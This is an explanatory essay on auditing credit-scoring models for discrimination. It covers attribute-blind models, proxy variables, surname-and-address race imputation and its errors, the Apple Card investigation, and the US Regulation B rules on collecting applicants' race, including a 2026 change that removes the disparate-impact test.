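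Overall accuracy barely improved despite the better calibration. One common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The blind model scored 0.665 and the model with race and gender scored 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error.

The study has important limits. The researchers checked the second model using the same imputed attributes it had received, so they showed good calibration only for imputed groups, which may not match borrowers' actual groups. The platform could not estimate race for about 15% of borrowers or gender for 17%. Coots and colleagues think imputation may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. The profit test covers only people who received loans, so a lender could reject minority applicants at random, price the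 remaining loans fairly, and still pass the test.

An auditor without any estimate of race or gender could not have detected these differences between groups. The auditor would have seen only the overall return on the platform's loans, and a model can match the overall default rate while overestimating risk for some groups and underestimating it for others. Access to the platform's risk model mattered much less, because the profit gaps can be calculated from repayments and group labels alone, and checking calibration requires only those data plus interest rates.

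### Simulated mortgages

After a complaint in 2019 that a man had received a credit line twenty times as large as his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms had no information about customers' gender. Gillis's 2022 law review article *The Input Fallacy* cites this as an example of the common mistake of thinking that controlling an algorithm's inputs is enough to stop it from discriminating.

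The argument builds on an earlier simulation in Gillis and Spiess's *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019). They used records of mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990, which include each applicant's race. The records show whether lenders approved the applications but not whether borrowers repaid, so Gillis and Spiess simulated defaults from the approval decisions and adjusted them to match realistic overall rates. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated applicants with about fifty variables each, and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others.

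When the model had race as an input, its predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Removing race left much of the difference in place. Also removing the ten variables most strongly correlated with race shrank the gap but did not eliminate it. The paper presents these gaps only as graphs and warns against treating them as estimates for real borrowers.

The first result is less striking than it looks because Gillis and Spiess built their simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. The model therefore barely used race, and removing it could not change much. The second result is more useful to a lender because it shows how much of a gap can remain after removing the most obvious proxies. However, the simulated defaults partly reflect how loan officers judged applicants in 1990, so real repayments might have given a different gap.

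Gillis and Spiess also tested whether an auditor could learn much by checking which inputs a model uses. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso regression to each. Lasso selects some of the available variables and ignores the rest, and its choices from more than eighty variables varied considerably between samples. Yet the distribution of predicted risk within each group was similar across the three models whose predictions they plotted. An auditor reading the lists of variables might have approved one model and rejected another for containing a suspected proxy, even though each group would have fared about the same under both.

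Gillis then measured how well the remaining inputs could predict an attribute that a lender had removed. A model given the other variables in the Boston records predicted whether applicants were older or younger than the local median age with an AUC of 0.84, and whether they were married with an AUC of 0.9. These records contain mostly traditional mortgage variables, and newer data such as shopping histories would probably reveal more. A high AUC means that a pricing model could recover the attribute, but the model may not do so.

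The article also claims that the mortgage variables predict whether a borrower is Black better than postal areas do, but it reports an AUC of 0.86 for postal areas and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which contradicts the claim. The two figures may have been swapped. If the claim is correct, it is a useful warning to lenders who delete only zip codes.

Removing race can even create a gap where none should exist. Gillis describes a lender that wants to know applicants' ability, which affects their earnings and is equally common in every group. The lender can see only whether someone went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two groups are the same size, half of each has high ability, and the risk of default is 10% for people with high ability and 30% for everyone else. Everyone with high ability in the majority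 goes to college, but only half of those in the minority do. Nobody with low ability goes in either group.

| | Went to college | Did not go | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, majority | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| True risk, minority | 10% | 23.3% | 20% |
| Blind model, majority | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| Blind model, minority | 10% | 26% | 22% |

Minority applicants without a degree are less risky than majority applicants without one, because more of them have high ability. The blind model has to predict 26% for both, which creates a gap of four percentage points in average predicted default between groups that default equally often. A model with race as an input would predict 23.3% for the minority applicants and 30% for the majority applicants, and the gap would vanish. An auditor would need data on both race and repayment to find the problem.

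Another proposal would limit lenders to a list of approved inputs. When Gillis restricted the simulated lender to a few traditional variables, its predictions became less accurate and bunched closer together. Such a list could also exclude people whom traditional variables describe poorly. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, about 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records that a widely available scoring model could not score.

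Gillis and Spiess prefer testing a lender's prices to testing its inputs. A regulator would apply the lender's pricing rule to its own set of borrowers, whose race is on record. The lender would not have to collect data on race, and the regulator could run the test before any customer received a price. The result depends heavily on which borrowers the regulator uses. In the simulation, the same rule gave similar predictions for each group in the more rural parts of the Boston area but quite different predictions in the more urban Suffolk County. Gillis and Spiess therefore recommend using the same borrowers to compare lenders, and keeping the data secret so that lenders cannot tune their models to pass.

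The regulator would still have to decide which applicants are similar enough to deserve the same price. The more characteristics it adjusts for, the less disparity it will find, a problem that Jung and colleagues call included-variable bias. The regulator's records must also contain every input that the lender's model uses, which is difficult if the model relies on shopping histories. Unless the records also include repayments, the test will show that prices differ but not whether risk does, so it could not have revealed what Coots and colleagues found.

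### Facebook's two audience tools

Outside researchers can seldom compare a blind model in commercial use with a version that has the attribute. A legal settlement allowed Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) to do so in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, called the source audience, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook settled a year later and introduced a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. The new tool ignores age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests and zip code. Advertisers could still use Lookalike Audiences for other ads.

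The researchers built source audiences from public voter records, so they knew the gender of everyone on each list. They gave the same lists to both tools, then showed the resulting audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine. They chose a neutral advertisement because Facebook automatically detects job, housing and credit ads and would not have let them use the old tool for those. Their results came from the age and gender data that Facebook gives advertisers about the people who see each ad.

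When the source audience was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one, which used none of those inputs. A tool with no information about gender would presumably have come much closer to an even split. The researchers also tried lists with other proportions of men and women, and lists skewed by age. Many of the differences between the two tools were too small to distinguish from chance. In another trial, they acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook employees. The new tool's audience skewed heavily towards men aged 25 to 34.

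These percentages describe the people who saw the ads rather than everyone in the audience each tool selected. Facebook's delivery system determines who within an audience sees an ad, and it can add its own skew. Because the researchers used the same ad with both tools, this affects the comparison less than it affects either percentage alone.

Race was harder to study because Facebook does not report it to advertisers, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They gave both tools source lists of either 10,000 white voters or 10,000 Black voters. They used Facebook's estimates of audience size to gauge how much the resulting audiences overlapped with much larger lists of other white and Black voters. Both tools reproduced the racial make-up of the source lists to some extent. This evidence is rougher than the evidence on gender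 because Facebook gives its estimates as ranges and the larger lists cover voters in only one state.

Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company removed the inputs it had agreed to remove, but the remaining inputs still produced skewed results. Facebook still included gender and age in its reports to advertisers after removing them from the tool, so anyone who could pay for some ads could repeat the audit for gender and age. Without the voter records, an auditor would have had no data on race to compare.

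### The case for leaving the attribute out

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, defend omitting the sensitive attribute, the policy that these other researchers criticise. They argue from theory and experiments that omitting it can reduce discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Model multiplicity means that, for a given task, there are often many models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. If some of those models don't use the sensitive attribute, a lender may lose very little accuracy by choosing one of them.

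The critics' own results support the claim about accuracy. Coots and colleagues' two models had almost the same AUC, and Gillis and Spiess's lasso regressions used quite different variables to produce similar predictions. Whether omitting the attribute reduces discrimination depends partly on what counts as discrimination. If it means charging some groups more than others, the blind model in the fintech study does better, because adding race and gender would raise prices for Black borrowers and men, who already paid slightly more on average. The blind model does worse under the definition Coots and colleagues use, which is charging people different prices for the same risk.

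Leaving the attribute out helps a group whose members are riskier than their other inputs suggest, because the model underestimates their risk, and hurts a group whose members are safer than those inputs suggest. Both effects occurred in the fintech study.

| Case | What the attribute adds to the other inputs | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Race in the fintech loans (Coots and colleagues) | Black borrowers are riskier than the inputs suggest | Black borrowers pay less for the same risk |
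| Gender in the fintech loans (Coots and colleagues) | Women are safer than the inputs suggest | Women pay more for the same risk |
| Race in the simulated mortgages (Gillis and Spiess) | No direct effect on default, by assumption | Much of the gap in predicted risk remains |
| Race in the college example (Gillis) | Minority applicants without degrees are safer than the inputs suggest | A gap appears between equally risky groups |
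| Gender in the all-women list (Sapiezynski and colleagues) | Everyone on the source list is a woman | The skew falls slightly |

Removing gender made little difference in the Facebook case, even though gender was what the people on the list had in common. This is probably because a social network records much of what people do online, and those records can presumably reveal most users' gender. On the fintech platform, removing race and gender visibly affected prices, evidently because the other variables lacked some information about risk that those attributes would have supplied.

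A lender cannot tell in advance which of these situations it is in. Model multiplicity makes the problem harder, because two models with the same overall accuracy can treat a group quite differently. Anyone defending a blind model on Höltgen and Oliver's grounds therefore has to compare its results for each group with those of alternative models, which requires data on the attribute withheld from the model.

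## Can an auditor estimate an attribute that nobody recorded?

If a lender never asked its customers which group they belong to, an auditor can try to estimate it. Coots and colleagues used estimates of this kind to measure the profit gaps. Almost every lender has its customers' names and addresses, and in the United States both reveal a good deal about race. The reliability of the resulting gap depends more on which people the estimates get wrong than on how often the estimates are right.

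### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual US method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Most US lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to collect applicants' race, so staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimate it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how they do this.

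The method starts with the surname. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of the people who have each common surname, and the auditor takes those shares as a first guess, or prior. The auditor then works out what fraction of each group's national population lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, multiplies the two figures, and rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. For surname *s*, neighbourhood *g* and group *r*:

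P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 25% are Black, and the applicant lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood of 2,000 people. Suppose also that the country has 200 million white, 40 million Black, 60 million Hispanic and 20 million Asian residents. The surname and neighbourhood are invented, but the national totals are close to the real ones.

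| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents of the neighbourhood | Residents per million of the group nationally | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 400 | 2 | 1.4 | 13.6% |
| Black | 25% | 1,400 | 35 | 8.75 | 85.2% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 150 | 2.5 | 0.075 | 0.7% |
| Asian | 2% | 50 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The surname alone suggested a white applicant, but adding the address reversed that estimate. An address can also mislead. In a neighbourhood of 1,800 white, 40 Black, 120 Hispanic and 40 Asian residents, the same surname gives a 3.8% probability of being Black, so BISG would almost certainly miss a Black applicant who lived there. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for BISG, reports that the method has an overall error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters, and cites earlier work showing that it often misclassifies members of minorities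 in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this condition fails for the Census category "Asian", because an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in the category to live in the eastern states and to have a high income. It also fails when relatives share a surname and live near one another.

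The surname table also omits names that appear fewer than 100 times in the Census. For people with those names, standard BISG has only the address. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that in Florida, Hispanic voters make up 17% of those whose surnames are in the table and 36% of those whose surnames are missing. In North Carolina, the figures are 4% and 22%.

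### Errors in either direction

The auditor must now use each person's set of probabilities to estimate the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of doing this. A thresholded estimate puts each person in the group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, and drops anyone with no probability above it. A weighted estimate counts each person in every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, so the applicant in the table would count as 0.852 of a Black applicant and 0.136 of a white one.

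In the earlier worked example, the blind model scored people in the district 14.8 and everyone else 11.2, and the true gap between the groups was 2.16. Suppose the auditor has no record of group, and labels everyone in the district as group 1 and everyone else as group 0. Four in five of these labels are right, but the measured gap is 14.8 − 11.2 = 3.6, which is two thirds too large. This is because the auditor has put the high-scoring members of group 0 in group 1 and the low-scoring members of group 1 in group 0.

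Now suppose the auditor labels people by a separate indicator, perhaps a surname, that is also right for 80% of each group but is unrelated to district within either group. People labeled 1 score 0.8 × 14.08 + 0.2 × 11.92 = 13.65 on average, and people labeled 0 score 12.35. The measured gap is 1.30, well below the true gap of 2.16.

| What the auditor infers group from | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
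|---|---|---|
| The district, which the model also uses | 3.60 | 2.16 |
| A separate indicator of equal accuracy | 1.30 | 0.78 |

*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the general rule behind the 1.30. If the outcome is unrelated to people's names once their race and location are known, labels shrink the gap within each location by a fraction equal to the sum of two error rates: the share of people labelled 1 who belong to group 0, and the share labelled 0 who belong to group 1. Here both rates are 0.2, so the gap shrinks by 40%, from 2.16 to 1.30.

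Weighting by the district gives exactly the right answer, and Chen and colleagues' formula explains why. If Z stands for whatever the auditor infers group from, the error in the weighted average for group *u* is

−E[Cov(1{R = u}, Y | Z)] / P(R = u)

The covariance measures whether members of the group get better or worse outcomes than other people with the same Z. Everyone in the district has the same score, so the covariance is zero. Chen and colleagues note that it will be zero for any automated decision if Z includes all of the model's inputs. This gives an auditor of an attribute-blind model an advantage in principle, but the auditor would need data that link race to every input. Census tables do not link race to anyone's debts or missed payments.

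The advantage also disappears when the auditor compares repayment instead of scores. In the example, the true gap in recorded risk is 6 points, but weighting by district gives 2.16, the same as the gap in scores. The auditor would conclude that the model estimates both groups' average risk correctly, when it underestimates group 1's by 1.92 points and overestimates group 0's by the same amount. An auditor who infers the attribute only from the model's own inputs cannot detect differences in risk that the model misses.

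Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The public records omit names, so the researchers inferred race from the racial make-up of each census tract. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

Thresholding failed because the Black and Hispanic applicants it identified lived mainly in tracts where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Weighting failed because, in most tracts, lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off looked better only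 because two opposite errors partly cancelled, and an auditor could not rely on that happening elsewhere.

The regulator used BISG in the investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally in 2013, and critics argued that the method exaggerated the harm. Chen and colleagues' results make this criticism plausible for thresholded estimates, but they don't show how large the true gap in Ally's loans was.

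### The range of gaps that fit the data

An auditor in this position holds two sets of records. The lender's records link names and addresses to decisions, and the Census records link names and addresses to race, but nothing links race to decisions directly. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that two such datasets, however large, generally cannot determine the racial gap in decisions. They propose calculating every gap consistent with both datasets.

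Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from a district where 80 of the applicants belong to group 1, and approves 50. It receives another 100 from outside the district, where 20 belong to group 1, and approves 80. In the district, between 30 and 50 of the approved applicants must belong to group 1, since only 20 applicants there do not. Outside it, the number is between 0 and 20. Group 1 therefore received between 30 and 70 of the 130 approvals, and group 0 received between 60 and 100. Each group has 100 applicants, so group 0's approval rate could be anywhere from 70 percentage points higher than group 1's to 10 points lower. A thresholded estimate would give a gap of 30 points and a weighted one 18, but neither would show this range.

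Better proxies narrow the range of possible gaps. If 98 applicants in the district and only 2 outside it belonged to group 1, the gap would be between 26 and 34 points with the same approvals. An auditor could then report discrimination in outcomes with some confidence without knowing anyone's race for certain. Kallus and colleagues also show how to narrow the range with mild assumptions about how smoothly outcomes vary.

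A stronger assumption can yield a single figure. McCartan and colleagues assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Differences in outcomes between surnames then reflect differences between races, and their method, BIRDiE, uses them to correct the estimate. They tested it on North Carolina voter records, in which the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The usual BISG estimate of this gap was 24.1 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.5.

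Party registration may be an easier case than most. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) finds that BIRDiE overstates racial gaps in outcomes that vary strongly with geography, such as living in an area with above-median income. Credit decisions may well vary with geography too. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests using the surname without the address when location is known to cause problems. This removes the source of the bias but makes the estimates noisier, so the auditor needs data on more people.

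### Errors measured in 2026

Several southern states ask voters for their race, which lets researchers compare imputed race with voters' answers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* did this for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, using a version of BISG that adds first names. The labels were right for 81% of voters. The 73.9% accuracy the paper gives for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who reported being Black. The method identified only 65% of the voters who reported being Black and labelled 32% of them white.

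The paper then attached car insurance prices to these voters, using the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 higher than white voters. If mislabelling had only mixed the groups together, the gap would have shrunk to $1.71. Imputed race instead exaggerated the gap to $3.42, because zip code helped determine both the premium and the label, as the district did in the worked example. For Asian voters, the same labels understated the gap, at $1.77 instead of $2.04. Controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the exaggeration for Black voters.

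Estimating race from names is also less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men in the same groups, and much of the difference comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, examined more than 38 million voters in six states. The version that uses first names was right for 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, the method was right for 13.5% using the new surname and 40.1% using the old one.

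These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors do not average out. BIRDiE estimated the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters at nearly twice its actual size, because a married surname violates its central assumption. A lender's auditor who wanted to know how a model treats Asian women would face the same difficulty, since marriage affects household finances as well as names.

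Inferred labels can produce errors even in estimates of group size. Chasalow and colleagues found that giving every Florida voter the most likely label overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while adding up the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points. A similar error affects the screening of inputs. Sharma warns that imputing race makes the most revealing part of an input look less revealing than it is, and recommends lowering the threshold for flagging it.

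### The Apple Card investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services audited Goldman Sachs, an attribute-blind lender, after the 2019 complaints about the credit limits it set for women on the Apple Card. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints that November. It ran a regression on these data, read several thousand pages of records, and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each complainant's application.

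The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In the individual cases, the bank cited factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. The department found that spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

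The department could test for differences by sex even though the bank did not use it, but it is hard to judge how good the test was because the department did not explain how it knew applicants' sex. It might have used some record or inferred sex from first names. If it inferred sex, the errors need not have mattered much. If 5% of the people in each labelled group were mislabelled, and the errors were unrelated to outcomes, a gap of 2 percentage points would be measured as 1.8. Chance was hardly a problem either, since the standard error on the difference in approval rates would be about 0.16 points if half the applicants were women and about half of all applicants were approved.

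The choice of controls matters more, but the department didn't publish its list of controls, the size of any gap, or a margin of error. If the regression included all the inputs that the bank's model used, it was a "kitchen sink" regression and could not have detected proxy use. The department's finding about women and men with equivalent credit characteristics is open to this doubt, and it doesn't address whether the characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. The mortgage example suggests one way they could, and the department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. The department also didn't report comparing repayments, so its findings don't show whether women received less credit than their actual risk justified.

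### When an estimate is good enough

Imputed attributes are most useful for comparing averages across large groups of people. Errors in the labels increase the number of people an auditor needs. If the labels shrink the gap to 60% of its true size, as the separate indicator did, the auditor has to scale the result back up. Getting a standard error of one percentage point on a difference in approval rates then takes nearly 14,000 people in each group, rather than 5,000. A national lender can easily reach that number, but many small lenders can't. Adding more applicants doesn't correct errors that are related to the outcome.

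The groups also have to differ in their names or in where they live. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics (equivalent to the AUC) of 0.93 to 0.95 for how well BISG identifies white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. The method does much worse on smaller categories. Only 20% of the North Carolina voters it labelled "other" belonged to that category.

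If an auditor has good reason to think a lender treats Black applicants worse than white applicants with similar names and addresses, the weighted gap is probably too small, and the auditor can treat it as a minimum. Agreement between the two kinds of estimate is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since both fell short of the true gap with the separate indicator. A better check is to run the method on people whose race is known, as the CFPB did with mortgage applicants, although mortgage applicants may differ from people who apply for car loans or credit cards.

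BISG is still unsuitable for judging a single case. Even if its probabilities are accurate, about one in seven people with the 85% score in the first table is not Black.

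## What does discrimination law forbid collecting, and what does it require to be proved?

Auditors of US credit cards, car loans and personal loans usually have to estimate applicants' race because federal rules stop lenders from asking about it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned credit discrimination based only on sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds in 1976. In Regulation B, the set of rules that puts the Act into practice, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions.

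Mortgage lenders, on the other hand, have been required by Regulation B since 1977 to record the race or national origin, sex, marital status and age of people who apply to buy or refinance a home. In 1989 Congress imposed a similar duty on a wider range of home loans through the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Those records let Chen and colleagues check imputed race against applicants' own answers, which Coots and colleagues could not do because they studied personal loans.

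Small-business lending will partly follow the mortgage model. Another part of Regulation B requires many lenders to record the ethnicity, race and sex of a small firm's principal owners, and a revised version of that rule sets a compliance date of January 2028. Lenders still may not collect this information for most other credit, although an application form may offer titles such as Ms. and Mr., which can reveal the applicant's sex, if it says that choosing one is optional.

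### The Federal Reserve's decision in 2003

The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B and administered it until the CFPB took over in 2011. The Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) explains that the bar exists because lenders who can't ask about or note a characteristic are less likely to illegally take it into account. Fairness through unawareness applies the same reasoning to models.

The Board proposed lifting the ban in 1995, met mostly opposition, and withdrew the proposal the following year, saying that Congress should decide such a politically sensitive matter. But the Department of Justice and some bank regulators remained worried about discrimination in small-business and other lending. They cited anecdotal evidence, and stronger evidence would have been hard to get without records of race.

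In 1999 the Board tried again, with a proposal that would have allowed, but not required, lenders to record race, sex and similar characteristics for any kind of loan. Applicants could have declined to answer, and lenders still could not have used the answers in credit decisions. The Board received about 750 comments on its proposed changes to Regulation B, and more than 600 of them dealt with this issue.

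Most federal financial regulators supported the change, as did the Justice Department, the federal housing department, consumer groups, small businesses and a few banks. Enforcement agencies and others argued that data on applicants' race could do more to ensure fair lending than a ban on recording it. Most supporters thought compulsory collection would work even better, and some said the mortgage records had widened access to home loans for minority and low-income borrowers.

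Most of the lending industry wanted to keep the ban. Lenders expected that lifting it would bring pressure to collect the data, then lawsuits based on unreliable figures, and before long a costly legal duty to collect it. They also worried about losing customers who found the questions offensive. Some commenters believed the ban was working because it denied lenders the information they would need to discriminate. Others objected that the questions would invade applicants' privacy.

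The Board kept the ban. It thought that unrestricted collection carried some risk of misuse, for instance if lenders asked only certain applicants about their race, and it doubted that voluntary data would be reliable without common standards. Reliability matters to auditors too, because if a lender records race only for products on which it expects to look good, the racial gap in those records may be quite different from the gap in its lending as a whole.

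However, the Board thought lenders who wanted to check themselves should be able to, so it created an exception for self-tests. A self-test is a study or programme that a lender designs and uses specifically to find out whether it complies with the Act, and that produces information the lender could not get from its existing loan files. The lender has to tell applicants that answering is optional, that it wants the information for monitoring, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. It may fill in some missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname if it discloses this, so self-test data can also include imputed attributes.

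To claim the legal protection described below, the lender must keep the answers separate from its loan files. Only the people running the test may use them, except when the lender needs them to correct a probable violation. Lenders may hire an outside firm to run the test. Since April 2003, a lender has therefore been able to train an attribute-blind model and still give its auditors applicants' recorded race.

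The public may never learn what those auditors find. In 1996 Congress made self-tests privileged to encourage lenders to examine themselves candidly. Neither government agencies nor applicants who sue can obtain the results, as long as the lender takes appropriate corrective action whenever it finds a probable violation. The privilege covers only new information, so a lender that estimates race from the names and addresses already in its loan files probably gets no protection.

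### Three kinds of claim

The data an auditor needs also depend on what someone is trying to prove. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it gives its model race as an input and charges people more because of it, or if it picks zip codes in order to turn away Black applicants. To prove the second, a claimant needs evidence of why the lender chose those zip codes, such as design documents, emails or records of rejected alternatives.

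A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" that courts had developed in employment cases such as *Griggs*. A practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. To apply this test, an auditor needs outcomes for each group to measure the effect, repayment records to judge the business need, and other models to compare with the lender's own to see whether a less unequal one would meet that need as well.

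Proxy discrimination is often treated as a form of either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define it more narrowly than disparate impact, as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its connection with that group. The firm may not know that this is happening.

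Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning makes this kind of unintentional discrimination much more likely. If group membership helps predict the outcome, and no permitted input measures the underlying cause more directly, a model trained for accuracy will rely on inputs that stand in for the group. If the obvious stand-ins are removed, the model will use less obvious ones. Their argument describes omitted-variable bias and is consistent with Gillis's criticism of controlling inputs.

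| Claim | What the claimant must show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The lender used the attribute, or deliberately used a proxy for it | The model's inputs and evidence of why people chose them |
| Disparate impact | The practice has unequal effects that the lender cannot justify | Each person's group and outcome, repayment records, results from alternative models |
| Proxy discrimination (Prince and Schwarcz) | The input is useful partly because of what it reveals about the group | Each person's group, inputs and repayment |

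The two lenders in the worked example have identical models, but these claims apply to them differently. Both must justify the gap between the groups under an effects test. The second lender has a good justification, because the district itself predicts risk. The first lender's district predicts risk only because it indicates people's group, so only this lender commits proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

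Even so, the first lender might pass an effects test. The district explains 36% of the variation in that lender's recorded risk, and a model that gave it no weight would predict the same risk for everyone. A court would have to decide whether a prediction that works only by revealing race can meet a legitimate business need. Neither lender is liable for disparate treatment unless somebody chose the district because of who lives there.

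Prince and Schwarcz discuss several remedies. Regulators could limit firms to approved inputs, make them collect and disclose data on protected groups, or require models that isolate what the legitimate inputs predict by themselves. A lender could build such a model by training it with race and then neutralising race, as described earlier. Under Regulation B, most lenders would have to use imputed race, since they may not ask about race for that purpose.

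### The 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. The CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November and adopted it unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, deletes the effects test and states that the Act does not provide for one. A neutral criterion is now illegal under Regulation B only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

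The legal case for the change rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on a phrase about actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB argues that the credit law has no such language about effects, because it only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" certain characteristics.

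Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the same phrase in *Griggs* when describing disparate impact. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. They pointed out too that the home-lending section, one of those at issue in the 2015 case, contains no language about effects either. The CFPB answered that nearby wording implied liability for effects, and that the credit law has nothing comparable.

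The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact in credit. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The CFPB accepts that courts ultimately decide what the Act means, so a claimant can still argue that the rule is wrong.

The rule keeps the bar on asking about race and the self-test exception. Several commenters asked whether lenders could still check themselves by "proxy analysis", which uses imputed attributes to work out who their applicants are. The CFPB declined to say, replying that guidance on compliance would probably be "too nuanced and detailed to be appropriate for inclusion in a regulation" and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws. Lenders therefore face no new ban on such checks but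 have no assurance that they are safe.

The CFPB also refused lenders' request to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, leaving the question to the courts. An auditor's figures may therefore still count as evidence of intent, even though the rule no longer recognises liability for discriminatory effects.

### Race-conscious decisions and hidden intent

The CFPB argues that liability for effects pushes lenders towards making decisions based on race, which the Act forbids. To avoid liability, a lender has to look at how its policies affect each race and may then adjust them until the outcomes are balanced. The CFPB thinks this could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and it quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who complained in 2009 that similar provisions in employment law "place a racial thumb on the scales". It also fears that lenders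 will avoid new policies that could widen access to credit because they don't know how those policies would affect protected groups.

Opponents objected that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing by race. They noted that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact liability under other laws. Some added that credit differs from university admissions, where admitting one applicant means rejecting another.

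The CFPB's argument is weak against an audit that only measures a gap, since measuring it doesn't change anyone's loan. It is stronger when a lender acts on the result. Suppose a lender has two blind models of equal accuracy and chooses the one with the smaller racial gap. Both models treat applicants with identical inputs identically, but the lender used race to choose between them. The new wording covers proxies meant to give an advantage as well as those meant to do harm, so a cautious lawyer might advise against choosing a model on those grounds, or against measuring the gap at all.

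The main opposing argument is that intent is hard to prove, particularly for automated models. A training algorithm picks out a district because living there predicts default, and people at the lender may not know that the district also reveals race. The "kitchen sink" regression finds nothing in any blind model. Adding race to a regression of recorded outcomes can expose the first lender's proxy use, but the 2026 rule would still require evidence that someone intended it.

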